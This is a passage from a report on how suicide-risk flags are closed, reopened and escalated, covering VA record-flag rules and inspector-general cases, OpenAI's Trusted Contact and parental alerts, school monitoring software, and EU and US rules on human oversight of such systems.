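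## Rules for closing, reopening and escalating a flag

A clinician on duty has no time to work out how much evidence would justify a call, a police visit or an admission. She needs rules that settle beforehand what she may do alone, what she must record and how long a flag can wait for an answer. The VA has such rules for the high-risk warnings in its patients' records, called patient record flags, and its inspector general has published several accounts of staff who didn't follow them. Clinicians, not AI, set these flags, so they show how an organisation can govern the decision to close a flag but are not evidence of how well AI performs.

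### How the VA opens and closes a record flag

A record flag appears whenever anyone opens the patient's record. According to *Managing Risk and Care* (2025), the VA's current directive allows a flag only if staff need to know about the danger from their first contact with the patient and the danger outweighs the loss of privacy. A flag that stays up after the danger has passed no longer meets the second condition, so VA staff can't leave every flag open to be safe.

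Each VA medical centre has a suicide prevention coordinator, who decides with the patient's clinicians whether to set a flag. The coordinator must then set it within 24 hours and review it at least every 90 days, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide* (2019). At that time, VA policy required coordinators to remove a flag promptly once the high risk had resolved, but included no procedure for deciding whether it had. An expert panel had pointed out the same gap in 2008.

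The 2019 report concerns a patient in San Diego whose coordinator closed a flag in spring 2018 without contacting the patient or the treatment team. The patient had not used mental health services for more than two months and had no appointments booked. That summer the patient came to the emergency department, declined a voluntary admission and went home with a follow-up plan. The patient later died by suicide.

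The coordinator had little basis for closing the flag, because a patient who stops coming to appointments gives staff no sign that the danger has passed. But keeping the flag open might not have changed the outcome, since emergency staff assessed the patient's suicide risk anyway and the inspectors judged their assessment adequate.

The head of the VA's suicide prevention programme told the inspectors that a coordinator should not close a flag alone, but should consult the treatment team, show evidence that the risk has fallen and record the reasons. The VA later built part of this process into its software. The VA's *VA-MH HRS PATIENT RECORD FLAG Install Guide* (2021) describes a note template that coordinators must use for every decision about a flag, with extra space for the clinical reasons for closing one. The template's field names suggest that it covers suicidal intent and plans, recent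 self-harm, hospital stays, coping, and whether the patient is taking part in treatment.

Filling in the template and changing the flag are separate steps, so a coordinator can do one without the other. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Care Provided to a Patient Who Died by Suicide* (2026) describes such a case at the VA medical centre in Marion, Illinois. The patient had one flag from spring 2022 to early 2023 and another from summer 2023 to early 2024. When a coordinator removed the second flag, nobody wrote the closing note that the VA had required since May 2023.

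Since November 2023 the VA has also required coordinators to tell patients when a flag is added or removed, and to inform them that they may request a change to their record. Marion had no procedure for this, and the records contain no sign that anyone told the patient about either flag. The centre began sending letters in March 2025, and the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on the matter in May 2026.

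About a month before dying by suicide in spring 2024, the Marion patient told a nurse practitioner about depression, money worries and thoughts of being "better off dead". The second flag had already been closed, and the inspectors do not describe a third. Such thoughts may not have met the standard for a new flag, and the inspectors did not fault the patient's mental health treatment. Still, such a statement is a good reason to review a recently closed flag.

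The VA Office of Inspector General's *Comprehensive Healthcare Inspection Summary Report* (2022) identifies weak follow-up when flagged veterans missed mental health appointments. In another case, the office found that staff had not sent a patient the supportive messages that should follow a flag's closure.

A software change can also remove a flag without anyone deciding to close it. When the VA medical centre in Spokane, Washington, moved to a new records system, staff complained that flags had not transferred, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Care Coordination Deficiencies after the New Electronic Health Record Go-Live* (2022). The inspectors confirmed that flags had not activated for some patients, Federal News Network reports. A service that changes its software should compare its lists of open flags before and after the switch.

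### The risk that remains after closing

Patients remain at high risk after their flags close. *Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* reports 408 suicides per 100,000 person-years among 41,251 patients after closure. After adjustment, their suicide rate was about 12 times that of VA patients who had never had a flag. The rate was 682 per 100,000 in the year after a flag went up.

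These figures don't show that coordinators closed flags too early. Patients who have had a flag are at higher risk for years, so if the VA waited for their risk to fall to the average, it would close almost no flags. A fairer test would compare patients whose flags closed at 90 days with similar patients whose flags stayed open longer. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat closure as the end of care, and the VA's supportive letters are an inexpensive way to stay in touch.

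### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians who receive a flag from software have different worries from VA coordinators, who work with flags that they or their colleagues have set. For *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (2022), Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues held ten focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Most of the clinicians were interested in the software, but all ten groups raised the fear of liability. Clinicians worried about being held responsible if they sent home a patient whom the software had rated high risk and the patient then attempted suicide.

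That fear could lead to more admissions even if the software never recommends one. Clinicians in nine of the ten groups said they already referred high-risk patients for emergency evaluation or admission, while only two groups mentioned safety plans. If a hospital introduces flags without defining an adequate response, staff may choose the response that feels safest for themselves.

The groups also had practical requests:

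| Request or worry | Groups that raised it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Show which facts about the patient raised the score | 10 |
| Show how the score has changed over time | 9 |
| Set a standard procedure for responding and recording | 8 |
| Avoid alert fatigue | 7 |
| Send the alert to the clinician instead of waiting for her to look | 7 |
| Recommend specific treatments for specific scores | 4 |
| Don't recommend specific treatments | 3 |

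Clinicians disagreed on whether patients should see their own scores, and both views came up in six groups. The VA requires staff to tell patients about their record flags.

The reasons shown for a flag can mislead clinicians, although it is understandable to want them. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, 60 of the 68 clinicians with complete answers said that knowing the features behind a flag would influence treatment. They were more likely to change a decision because of increased suicidal thoughts than because of age or physical illness. A clinician who saw "frequent hospital stays" as the reason for a flag might therefore close it, even if the patient had newly diagnosed cancer and was among those one VA official thought REACH VET could help most.

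Clinicians in that survey said they were most likely to respond to a flag with a safety plan, but 21% said they would use a no-suicide contract, in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. Unlike a safety plan, a contract doesn't give the patient steps to take when the crisis returns, so a service should specify which of the two it expects clinicians to use.

In *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning*, Haroz, Grubin and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine case managers and supervisors before deciding how the tool would work. The interviewees came from the White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona and from two sites in the Navajo Nation. The White Mountain Apache Tribe requires people who live or work on its reservation to report suicidal thoughts and attempts, and trained case managers follow up each report in person.

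Many of those interviewed thought a flag would help them decide whom to visit first. They described risk as either high or low, so the tool shows only those two results. Some wanted to see the reasons for a flag to check it against their own judgement, but the data system couldn't supply them. None of them had used the tool, and their opinions could easily change after a few dozen flags. The hospital clinicians had likewise seen only a prototype with an invented patient.

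### Who may close a flag, and on what grounds

Wrongly closing a flag usually does more harm than leaving it open too long, so a service has good reason to let anyone raise a concern but only a few people close one. In the Apache programme, for example, a case manager who thinks someone is in danger can add that person to the high-risk list regardless of what the software shows, and the team reviews the whole list every two weeks. The published procedure includes no step that lets a case manager remove a flagged person alone.

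When only certain staff may close flags, open flags pile up while those staff are busy or away. A coordinator who has never met the patient may also know less than the therapist. To address this, the VA recommends that a coordinator decide after talking to the treatment team. The San Diego case shows why the VA wanted this arrangement, but one case can't establish that it prevents deaths.

Direct contact gives the reviewer evidence that rereading can't, but a denial alone isn't enough to close a flag. In the Vanderbilt data, a denial of suicidal thoughts cut the odds of an attempt by about two-thirds. If it did the same for Cerebral's flags, two in three of which were real crises, a patient who replied "I'm fine" would still have about a 40% chance of being in crisis. The rule should therefore require an answer that explains the flagged message, which is a higher standard than many services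 might expect.

Calling every patient before closing a flag would take 46 hours a month in the earlier example based on Cerebral's October figures, assuming ten minutes for each of the roughly 276 flags that reviewers closed. A service could allow exceptions when other facts make a call unnecessary, such as a colleague's confirmation that the patient is already in hospital. It also needs a rule for unanswered calls. Even in September 2021, 11% of the VA's attempts to reach flagged veterans failed. An unanswered call is not evidence that the patient is safe, so the flag should stay open and pass to someone else.

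Of these safeguards, a recorded reason has the most direct evidence. Researchers read the closing notes for 224 veterans who had attempted suicide and received a record flag. 98 of the notes contained only a statement that the patient no longer met the criteria, while the other 126 included a review of at least one criterion. The odds of a later attempt were 2.2 times as high among patients whose notes had no such review (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.78).

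The interval only just excludes no difference, and the study was observational. A fuller note can't protect a patient by itself, but it may be a sign that the coordinator reviewed the case properly. If so, forcing hurried staff to write more would produce longer notes without improving their decisions. The type of note was unrelated to the patient and hospital characteristics the researchers examined, which makes it a little less likely that the brief notes simply belonged to sicker patients.

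A useful form would record separately whether the classification was right and what the reviewer did. Cerebral's buttons recorded only the first. The reviewer could also add one sentence stating the fact that justified closing the flag, such as "he says he resigned tonight and starts a new job on Monday". This takes perhaps half a minute and gives the next reader something to check.

### Deadlines, second readers and audits

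An unanswered flag has the same effect as a closed one, except that nobody has taken responsibility for it. To prevent this, the flag passes to a supervisor or a second clinician after a time limit. The VA allows a day to set a record flag and a week for each step of REACH VET. Those periods suit a risk that lasts for months, but a message about a crisis tonight needs an answer within minutes.

The time limit need not create much work. Cerebral's specialists answered half of their flags within about a minute. If they answered half of the remaining flags in each further minute, about 25 of the month's 791 flags would still be waiting after five minutes, and fewer than one after ten. Real delays would be less regular because one long call can hold up several flags at once, but a service most needs a backup at those times. Time limits are a recommendation, and a service would have to try several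 to find the best one.

A second reader can catch wrong closures. In the same example, 26 of the 276 closures were mistakes. If a colleague reread every closure, caught half of the mistakes and wrongly objected to 5% of the correct closures, she would find 13 people in crisis and prompt about 13 needless calls. At a minute per closure, the rereading would take less than five hours a month.

A service with fewer staff could limit the second reading to closed flags with high scores, because a closure that contradicts a confident classification is more likely to be wrong. This would miss mistaken closures at lower scores, and it depends on the scores being well calibrated. The second reader should decide before seeing the first reader's decision, as in a blind audit.

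The evidence for requiring a second approval is indirect and mixed. At the Allegheny County child-protection hotline, having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from closing cases that the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. For crisis flags, that drawback is acceptable if keeping a flag open means another phone call, but not if it means a police visit.

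Random audits measure how often flags are closed wrongly, but they come too late to help most of the people concerned. The inspector general's reports on San Diego and Marion both began with a death, and knowing the outcome can affect how a reviewer judges the earlier decisions. A random audit also covers careless decisions that turned out well. The earlier calculations showed that it needs several hundred closures to give a useful error rate, so a small service will have to wait many months.

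### When to show the score

In the Apache programme, the software gives its result only after the case manager has met the person and filled in the follow-up form. This order is partly technical, because the software uses the answers on the form, but it also prevents the score from affecting what she notices or how she judges it during the visit.

The protection is incomplete, because the result can still change the case manager's mind afterwards. Haroz and colleagues set the cutoff so that few people at low risk would get a flag, and they relied on case managers to recognise the people the software missed. This works only if a case manager who came away worried stays worried when the screen shows "low risk". Case managers also disagreed about what to look for. Some thought people who talked openly about an attempt were in more danger, while others were more concerned about those who denied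 it.

A message service can hide the score and any highlighted words until the reviewer has read the conversation and recorded a first impression. It can't hide the flag itself, because the flag brings the message to her. This conflicts with the hospital clinicians' request to see the reasons for a score, but showing the reasons second would be a fair compromise. The experiments on wrong medical advice make the idea plausible, but a service should test it on its own reviewers, since a rule that slows every decision could do more harm than good.

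### Reopening a closed flag

When a clinician records new suicidal behaviour, the VA's software sends a coordinator a request. The coordinator must respond by setting a flag, deciding against one, or noting that one is already in place.

This trigger is set off only by suicidal behaviour, so the Marion patient's thoughts of being better off dead might never have activated it. A crisis service could add other triggers, such as a worrying new message, a call from a relative or a missed appointment soon after a closure. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-MH HRS PATIENT RECORD FLAG TEMPLATE UPDATE Install Guide* (2024) already tells staff to follow the VA's outreach procedures when a flagged patient misses or cancels an appointment, but only while the flag is open.

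More triggers would produce more false alarms, mostly about people staff already know. The greater danger is that a reviewer closes the second flag because someone closed the first. A new flag should therefore show the earlier closure and its reason, and the reviewer should have to say whether that reason still holds. Like most of these rules, this recommendation has not been tested in a trial.

### Escalating in steps

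A service also needs rules for strong responses, because they can do harm. At Crisis Text Line, a supervisor has to consider the case before anyone contacts emergency services. A clinician should be able to call or write to a patient without permission. Requiring permission makes sense for closing a flag that may be true and for sending someone to the patient's home against his wishes, the two decisions that can go badly wrong.

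The case managers whom Haroz and colleagues interviewed described several ways to respond without force. They might offer a ride to a counsellor, sit with the person and help with the forms. For someone in urgent danger, they could arrange transport to the emergency department, calling the police to help only if necessary. Staff at an online clinic can't offer a ride, but they can stay on the phone, ask a friend to come over or book an appointment for the morning.

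### An illustration: one ambiguous message

The following procedure is an invented example for the night-shift worker's message. Its times and thresholds come from no actual service.

1. At 10:00 pm he writes, "I can't do this any more. After tonight I'm done." The flag reaches the clinician on duty at 10:08. If she has not opened it by 10:18, it goes to her supervisor as well.
2. She reads his messages from the past few weeks with the score hidden and records her first impression as "unclear". The score then appears.
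3. She opens his chart. His weeks of talk about quitting suggest an innocent meaning, and his suicide attempt four years ago makes a dangerous one more likely. Neither fact settles the matter, so she can't close the flag.
4. At 10:12 she writes to him and then calls. She asks what he meant, and she asks directly whether he is thinking about suicide.

What she does next depends on his answer.

| What she learns | What she does |
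|---|---|
| He resigned an hour ago, starts a day job on Monday and says he isn't thinking about suicide | Closes the flag, marks the message as a non-crisis and records his explanation. A colleague rereads the exchange before the end of the shift |
| "I'm fine, forget it" | Keeps the flag open, asks again about the message, and offers a longer call and an appointment with his therapist the next day |
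| He doesn't answer two calls in 20 minutes | Passes the case to her supervisor, who tries his emergency contact and keeps calling |
| He has thought about suicide but agrees to talk | Stays on the line, makes a safety plan with him and finds someone who can be with him tonight |
| He says he is about to act, then stops answering | Passes the case to her supervisor at once, who sends emergency services |

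The third row is the hardest. A man who works nights may well be at work at half past ten with his phone in a locker, so his silence is weak evidence of danger. The two-in-three accuracy of Cerebral's flags does not justify a police visit either, because Cerebral counted messages such as "I need help" as crises. The supervisor needs the probability that he is in danger tonight, which is lower. His emergency contact might tell her that he is on shift, or that he gave away his dog this morning. Giving away the dog would be a strong reason to send someone if nobody could reach him.

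Suppose he explains about the new job, and the clinician closes the flag at 10:30. His therapist will be notified in the morning and can reopen the flag if the explanation doesn't fit what she knows of him. At 2:00 am he writes again: "Sorry for everything." The software flags this message too, and the new flag includes the earlier message, his explanation and the reason for closing. The clinician can't reuse that reason, because the job explains why he was done with the night shift but not why he is apologising at that hour, so she calls him again.

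## Flag review at chatbot companies and in schools

The clinician who calls the night-shift worker back has his phone number, his chart and the authority to keep asking questions. If the worker had typed the same ten words into OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, instead of sending them to his therapist, a reviewer at OpenAI might have read the conversation. That reviewer might not be a clinician, would never have met him and would have no obvious way to ask what he meant. In American schools, the person who decides what to do about a flag may know the pupil well, but may also have the power to punish them.

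### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began rolling out an alert system for adults in May 2026. The company described the steps in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and in a help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

1. The user opens the settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative. That person has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do.
2. Automated systems monitor the user's chats for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
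3. If the systems find it, ChatGPT shows the user a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A "small team of specially trained people" reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers decide that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and asks the contact to check in. OpenAI doesn't share the chat.

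The feature works only on personal accounts, not on those run by an employer or university. OpenAI warns users that it isn't an emergency service.

The notice in step 3 protects privacy, because OpenAI promises that no reviewer will read a conversation for this purpose unless the user has seen the notice. It also gives the user time to avoid the alert. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if someone does so during the review.

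Reviewers can reasonably alert a user's friend on slight evidence, because a needless call from a friend does little harm. But the friend then has to make the harder decision while knowing less about the conversation than the reviewers do, and can't tell whether the user wrote one ambiguous line or described a plan.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the friend to ask plainly about suicide and to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. It adds that the friend isn't responsible for keeping the person safe. A frightened friend could still call the police over a message that the reviewers thought deserved only a check-in. The friend may also be asleep when the alert arrives. Each account can have only one contact, and OpenAI describes no second step for an unanswered alert.

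### What OpenAI has published about its reviewers

OpenAI doesn't state the reviewers' professional qualifications in its announcement or help pages. It developed the feature with guidance from a network of more than 260 licensed physicians, but that doesn't mean a physician or other clinician reads the flagged chats.

Those pages also don't give the number of alerts sent, the share of flags that reviewers closed, or an error rate for either decision. OpenAI has published figures for the chatbot's own behaviour, but they don't measure how often reviewers close true flags. On one model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, and the safety summaries that the system writes about conversations scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

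OpenAI could learn something about its alerts by asking contacts afterwards whether the person had been in danger, but it would still have to audit the flags its reviewers closed.

### Reviewing 1.2 million people a week

OpenAI reported in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had chats showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this share implies about 1.2 million people a week. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* cites OpenAI's statement that more than a million users a week express suicidal thoughts.

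If reviewers spent two minutes a week on each of these people, the work would take 40,000 hours a week, or 1,000 full-time jobs of 40 hours. About 240 reviewers would have to be working at any given time, around the clock, before allowing for breaks, holidays or busy evenings.

If the software also wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the other users, reviewers would have another 800,000 people to consider each week, and OpenAI would need about 670 more staff. Two minutes is also very little time to review a conversation that may have run for hours.

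A small team can handle the reviews only because most of these people never reach it. The software may flag a narrower group than the 0.15%, and alerts cover only accounts with a linked contact. If 1% of the 1.2 million people had a linked contact, the team would have 12,000 people to review each week. That would take ten full-time staff at two minutes per person, or 100 staff at twenty minutes. The other 1,188,000 would still get ChatGPT's replies and its referrals to crisis lines, but no human would review their cases for a Trusted Contact alert.

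The share of users with a contact therefore matters more than the reviewers' accuracy. If only 1% of the people in danger have linked a contact, even perfect reviewers can alert a contact for at most 1% of them. OpenAI told the US public broadcaster NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

An NPR reporter who looked for the feature in September 2026 found it hard to find. She used ChatGPT but had never seen it mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account got no prompt to set it up. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts.

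An emergency is a poor time to ask users to choose a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users beforehand. People in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts had asked for something similar, a contact they could choose in advance while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's prompt would persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since many suicidal people believe they are a burden on others. She wanted research on the feature's effects before believing that it saved lives.

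### Alerts to parents

OpenAI announced alerts for parents of teenagers in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The alerts require the parent and teenager to link their accounts, and are then on by default. Trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress before an alert goes out, and the parent can't read the chats. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent gets a notice.

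OpenAI wrote at the launch that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and that this was better than staying silent. That follows if missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, but alerting a parent isn't always safe. Adults choose their own trusted contact, whereas a teenager's alert goes to a parent, who may be the cause of the distress.

Delay is another weakness. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents could expect an alert hours after the flag. OpenAI published its one-hour aim seven months later, alongside Trusted Contact.

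In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that assesses technology for children, rated ChatGPT's version for teenagers an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) treats the failure to alert parents as the main finding. *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (CHIP, 2026), an article on a Polish technology site, adds that alerts often came late or not at all when teenagers discussed self-harm, depression or eating disorders. The criticism carries some weight because OpenAI had consulted the nonprofit about the controls, and one of the nonprofit's directors had called them "a good starting point".

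These accounts don't show which stage failed. The classifier may have missed the conversations, the reviewers may have closed the flags, or the flags may have waited too long in the queue. The alerts may also not cover some of the chats, since OpenAI promises them for serious self-harm concerns and not for depression or eating disorders in general. A better classifier would fix only the first of these problems.

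### When OpenAI contacts the police

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI commits to notifying police of an imminent and credible risk to other people. For users who may harm themselves, the 2026 document mentions crisis lines, trusted people and advice to seek emergency help, but not OpenAI calling the police.

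The 2025 policy therefore probably still holds for adults, although OpenAI doesn't restate it there. Teenagers may be an exception. When OpenAI launched the parental alerts, it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown. Separate counts for self-harm and violence would show whether the policy has changed. The company plans its first Community Safety Report for early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

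The policy is defensible for most flagged chats because police visits can do harm. It is much harder to defend when a user writes that he is about to act, stops replying and has no linked contact. A clinic supervisor would send emergency services to him, but at OpenAI his safety depends on whether he follows the chatbot's advice to call for help.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-known case of a chatbot company deciding not to escalate a flag involves violence to others. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. According to DW, the victims were her mother, her stepbrother, five children and a teacher.

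OpenAI has confirmed that its misuse-detection systems flagged her account about eight months before the shooting (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026) and that it banned the account in June 2025. It considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

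Newser's *Before Mass Shooting, OpenAI Flagged Teen's Activity* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Fortune (2026) cites the Journal's report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026). Their claims are allegations, and none of this reporting establishes that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

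The software flagged the account and reviewers banned the user, but the case did not meet OpenAI's rule for escalating it to the police. Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI said that under its changed rules the messages would have gone to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). In April, the company explained that a user may pose an imminent risk without naming a target, a means or a time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town that month for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

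Judging the looser rule requires knowing how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar messages and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. OpenAI gives neither figure in these statements.

The case is also a poor guide to handling suicide flags. Police can protect bystanders, who never agreed to bear the risk, but a police visit may hurt a suicidal user. Banning that user also makes little sense, because it would end the conversation in which ChatGPT can offer a crisis line.

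### Monitoring of pupils' school accounts

Adults choose to set up Trusted Contact, but pupils usually have no choice about whether their schools monitor their accounts. Gaggle, one of the best-known American monitoring products, serves about 1,500 school districts, according to the digital rights group EFF. The Budget (2024), the student newspaper of Lawrence High School in Kansas, reports that both AI and people review the images, documents and emails in pupils' school accounts. School staff then decide what to do about the alerts.

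The best-documented district is Lawrence, which launched Gaggle in November 2023. Gaggle sorts what it finds into three levels, according to beSpacific's *Lawrence school district using AI to look for ‘concerning behavior’*. It records minor offences such as swearing without sending an alert, and sends the school a non-urgent alert for "questionable content". In the first weeks after the launch, Gaggle made 408 detections, of which 188 became alerts. A spokesperson told the Lawrence Journal-World that the district's older keyword filter had produced 546,572 detections since Gaggle's launch, most of them false because the filter couldn't account for context. Gaggle's alerts still overwhelmed staff, and a district leader apologised to them.

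Over a later ten-month period, Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025), and over 200 came from homework. So about one alert in three was useful, compared with two in three at Cerebral. The comparison is rough, because Gaggle's alerts also cover matters such as nudity, and "non-issue" is a school official's opinion. An alert about a pupil who hid suicidal thoughts from the principal would count as a false alarm. The analysis also can't measure how many pupils in danger the software missed.

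Lawrence's figures became public only because the Associated Press requested the records. Companies don't publish their false alarm rates, so outsiders can't learn them unless a district keeps its own count. Gaggle advertises that it saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself. As with the VA's survey alerts, a count of alerts alone could not support such a claim.

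Some pupils had awkward conversations because of false alerts. One graduate told the Lawrence Journal-World that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Pupils in a photography class had to go to the principal's office because the software suspected nudity, although according to EFF they all maintain that their photographs showed none.

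Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an online joke that had set off school monitoring software, according to her mother. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest and a psychological evaluation, according to Ground News's summary of a lawsuit against the school system. Her case involved an apparent threat, not a suicide flag, but the same software searches for both, and a distressed pupil who hears of the arrest may not distinguish between them.

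School staff can reasonably defend the milder false alarms. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle alerts involved nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of the district, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. A counsellor there said that alerts let her meet pupils she doesn't know and build relationships with them. Counsellors can also ask a pupil what a sentence meant, which OpenAI's reviewers appear unable to do.

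That benefit depends on pupils trusting the adult who calls them in. Barbara Tholen, who advises the student journalists at Lawrence High School, told the school board that administrators "are no longer trusted adults but are perceived as spies". If she is right, pupils may stop writing about suicidal thoughts on school accounts. A school could reduce this risk by sending suicide flags to a counsellor who has no part in discipline.

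Current and former pupils have sued the Lawrence district over the monitoring, which they call unconstitutional. The district adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. It later stopped using Gaggle and cited that decision when it asked a federal judge to dismiss the case. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district did not tell the court it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which monitors pupils in the same way.

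## Law and liability when a flag is overridden

The pupils who sued the Lawrence school district object to software reading their files at all. But a clinician who closes a flag needs to know whether she may overrule the software, and she may have to defend that decision if the patient dies. Laws on AI and medical devices mostly cover whether she may overrule it. Malpractice law governs liability after a death, and the best evidence on how AI affects that liability comes from studies of mock jurors.

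### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets strict requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. The rules on human oversight are on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026. A company that supplies a high-risk system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can do the following:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
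- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

These powers would let the clinician on duty close the night-shift worker's flag, and would let a counsellor treat a low-ranked message as urgent. Article 14 doesn't specify when they should do so, and it doesn't require a call to the patient, a written reason or a clinical qualification.

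The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias also probably won't prevent errors on its own. The trained physicians in Pakistan still lost accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no such rule for crisis flags, so one reviewer may close a flag alone. A service could probably still require a second approval, because the reviewers' powers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

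### Which crisis systems are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police or medical help, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives as examples a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service and software that decides which emergency department patients are seen first. Under the draft guidelines, software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not high-risk.

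Having a human reviewer doesn't exempt software from the high-risk classification. One of the Commission's examples is software that listens to queued calls and alerts a call-taker to any that seem life-threatening. It is high-risk even though the call-taker makes the decision. A supplier can claim an exemption if the software doesn't profile people and either does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task or improves work that a person has already completed. A crisis classifier would be unlikely to qualify, because its main task is to judge how much danger someone is in.

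It is harder to say what counts as an emergency service. The Act doesn't define an emergency call, and the Commission suggests borrowing from EU telecoms law. Under that law, an emergency communication can be a text message, but it has to go to a centre run by a public authority or by a private organisation the country recognises. A national suicide line might well meet that test, but a company like Cerebral, whose patients mostly write about appointments and medication, might not, even though some of their messages are just as urgent.

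Risk scores based on health records are less likely to fall under this entry, because they don't classify calls or send help. They could still be high-risk as medical devices, which the Act covers separately. Another entry covers access to public services, but the European Commission would exclude software that only identifies people who need preventive care. That exclusion has a proviso about using the output to set priorities, so it might not cover a European version of REACH VET, which ranks patients for outreach.

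These guidelines are a draft, and the final version won't be binding either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission.

The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Commission's draft also describes an exemption for systems already on the market when the rules take effect, which lasts until their design changes significantly. A private crisis line that installs software in 2027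 may therefore not have to meet Article 14 for years.

### When the FDA treats a flag as a medical device

American device law gives more weight to how much time the clinician has. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software with a medical purpose can be one. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

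1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and diagnoses.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Its only citation for this is a 2004 conference paper, but the experiment with tissue samples found that time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often. The rule doesn't depend on that claim, because a specialist who has one minute can't check how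 a model reached its score, however sceptical she is.

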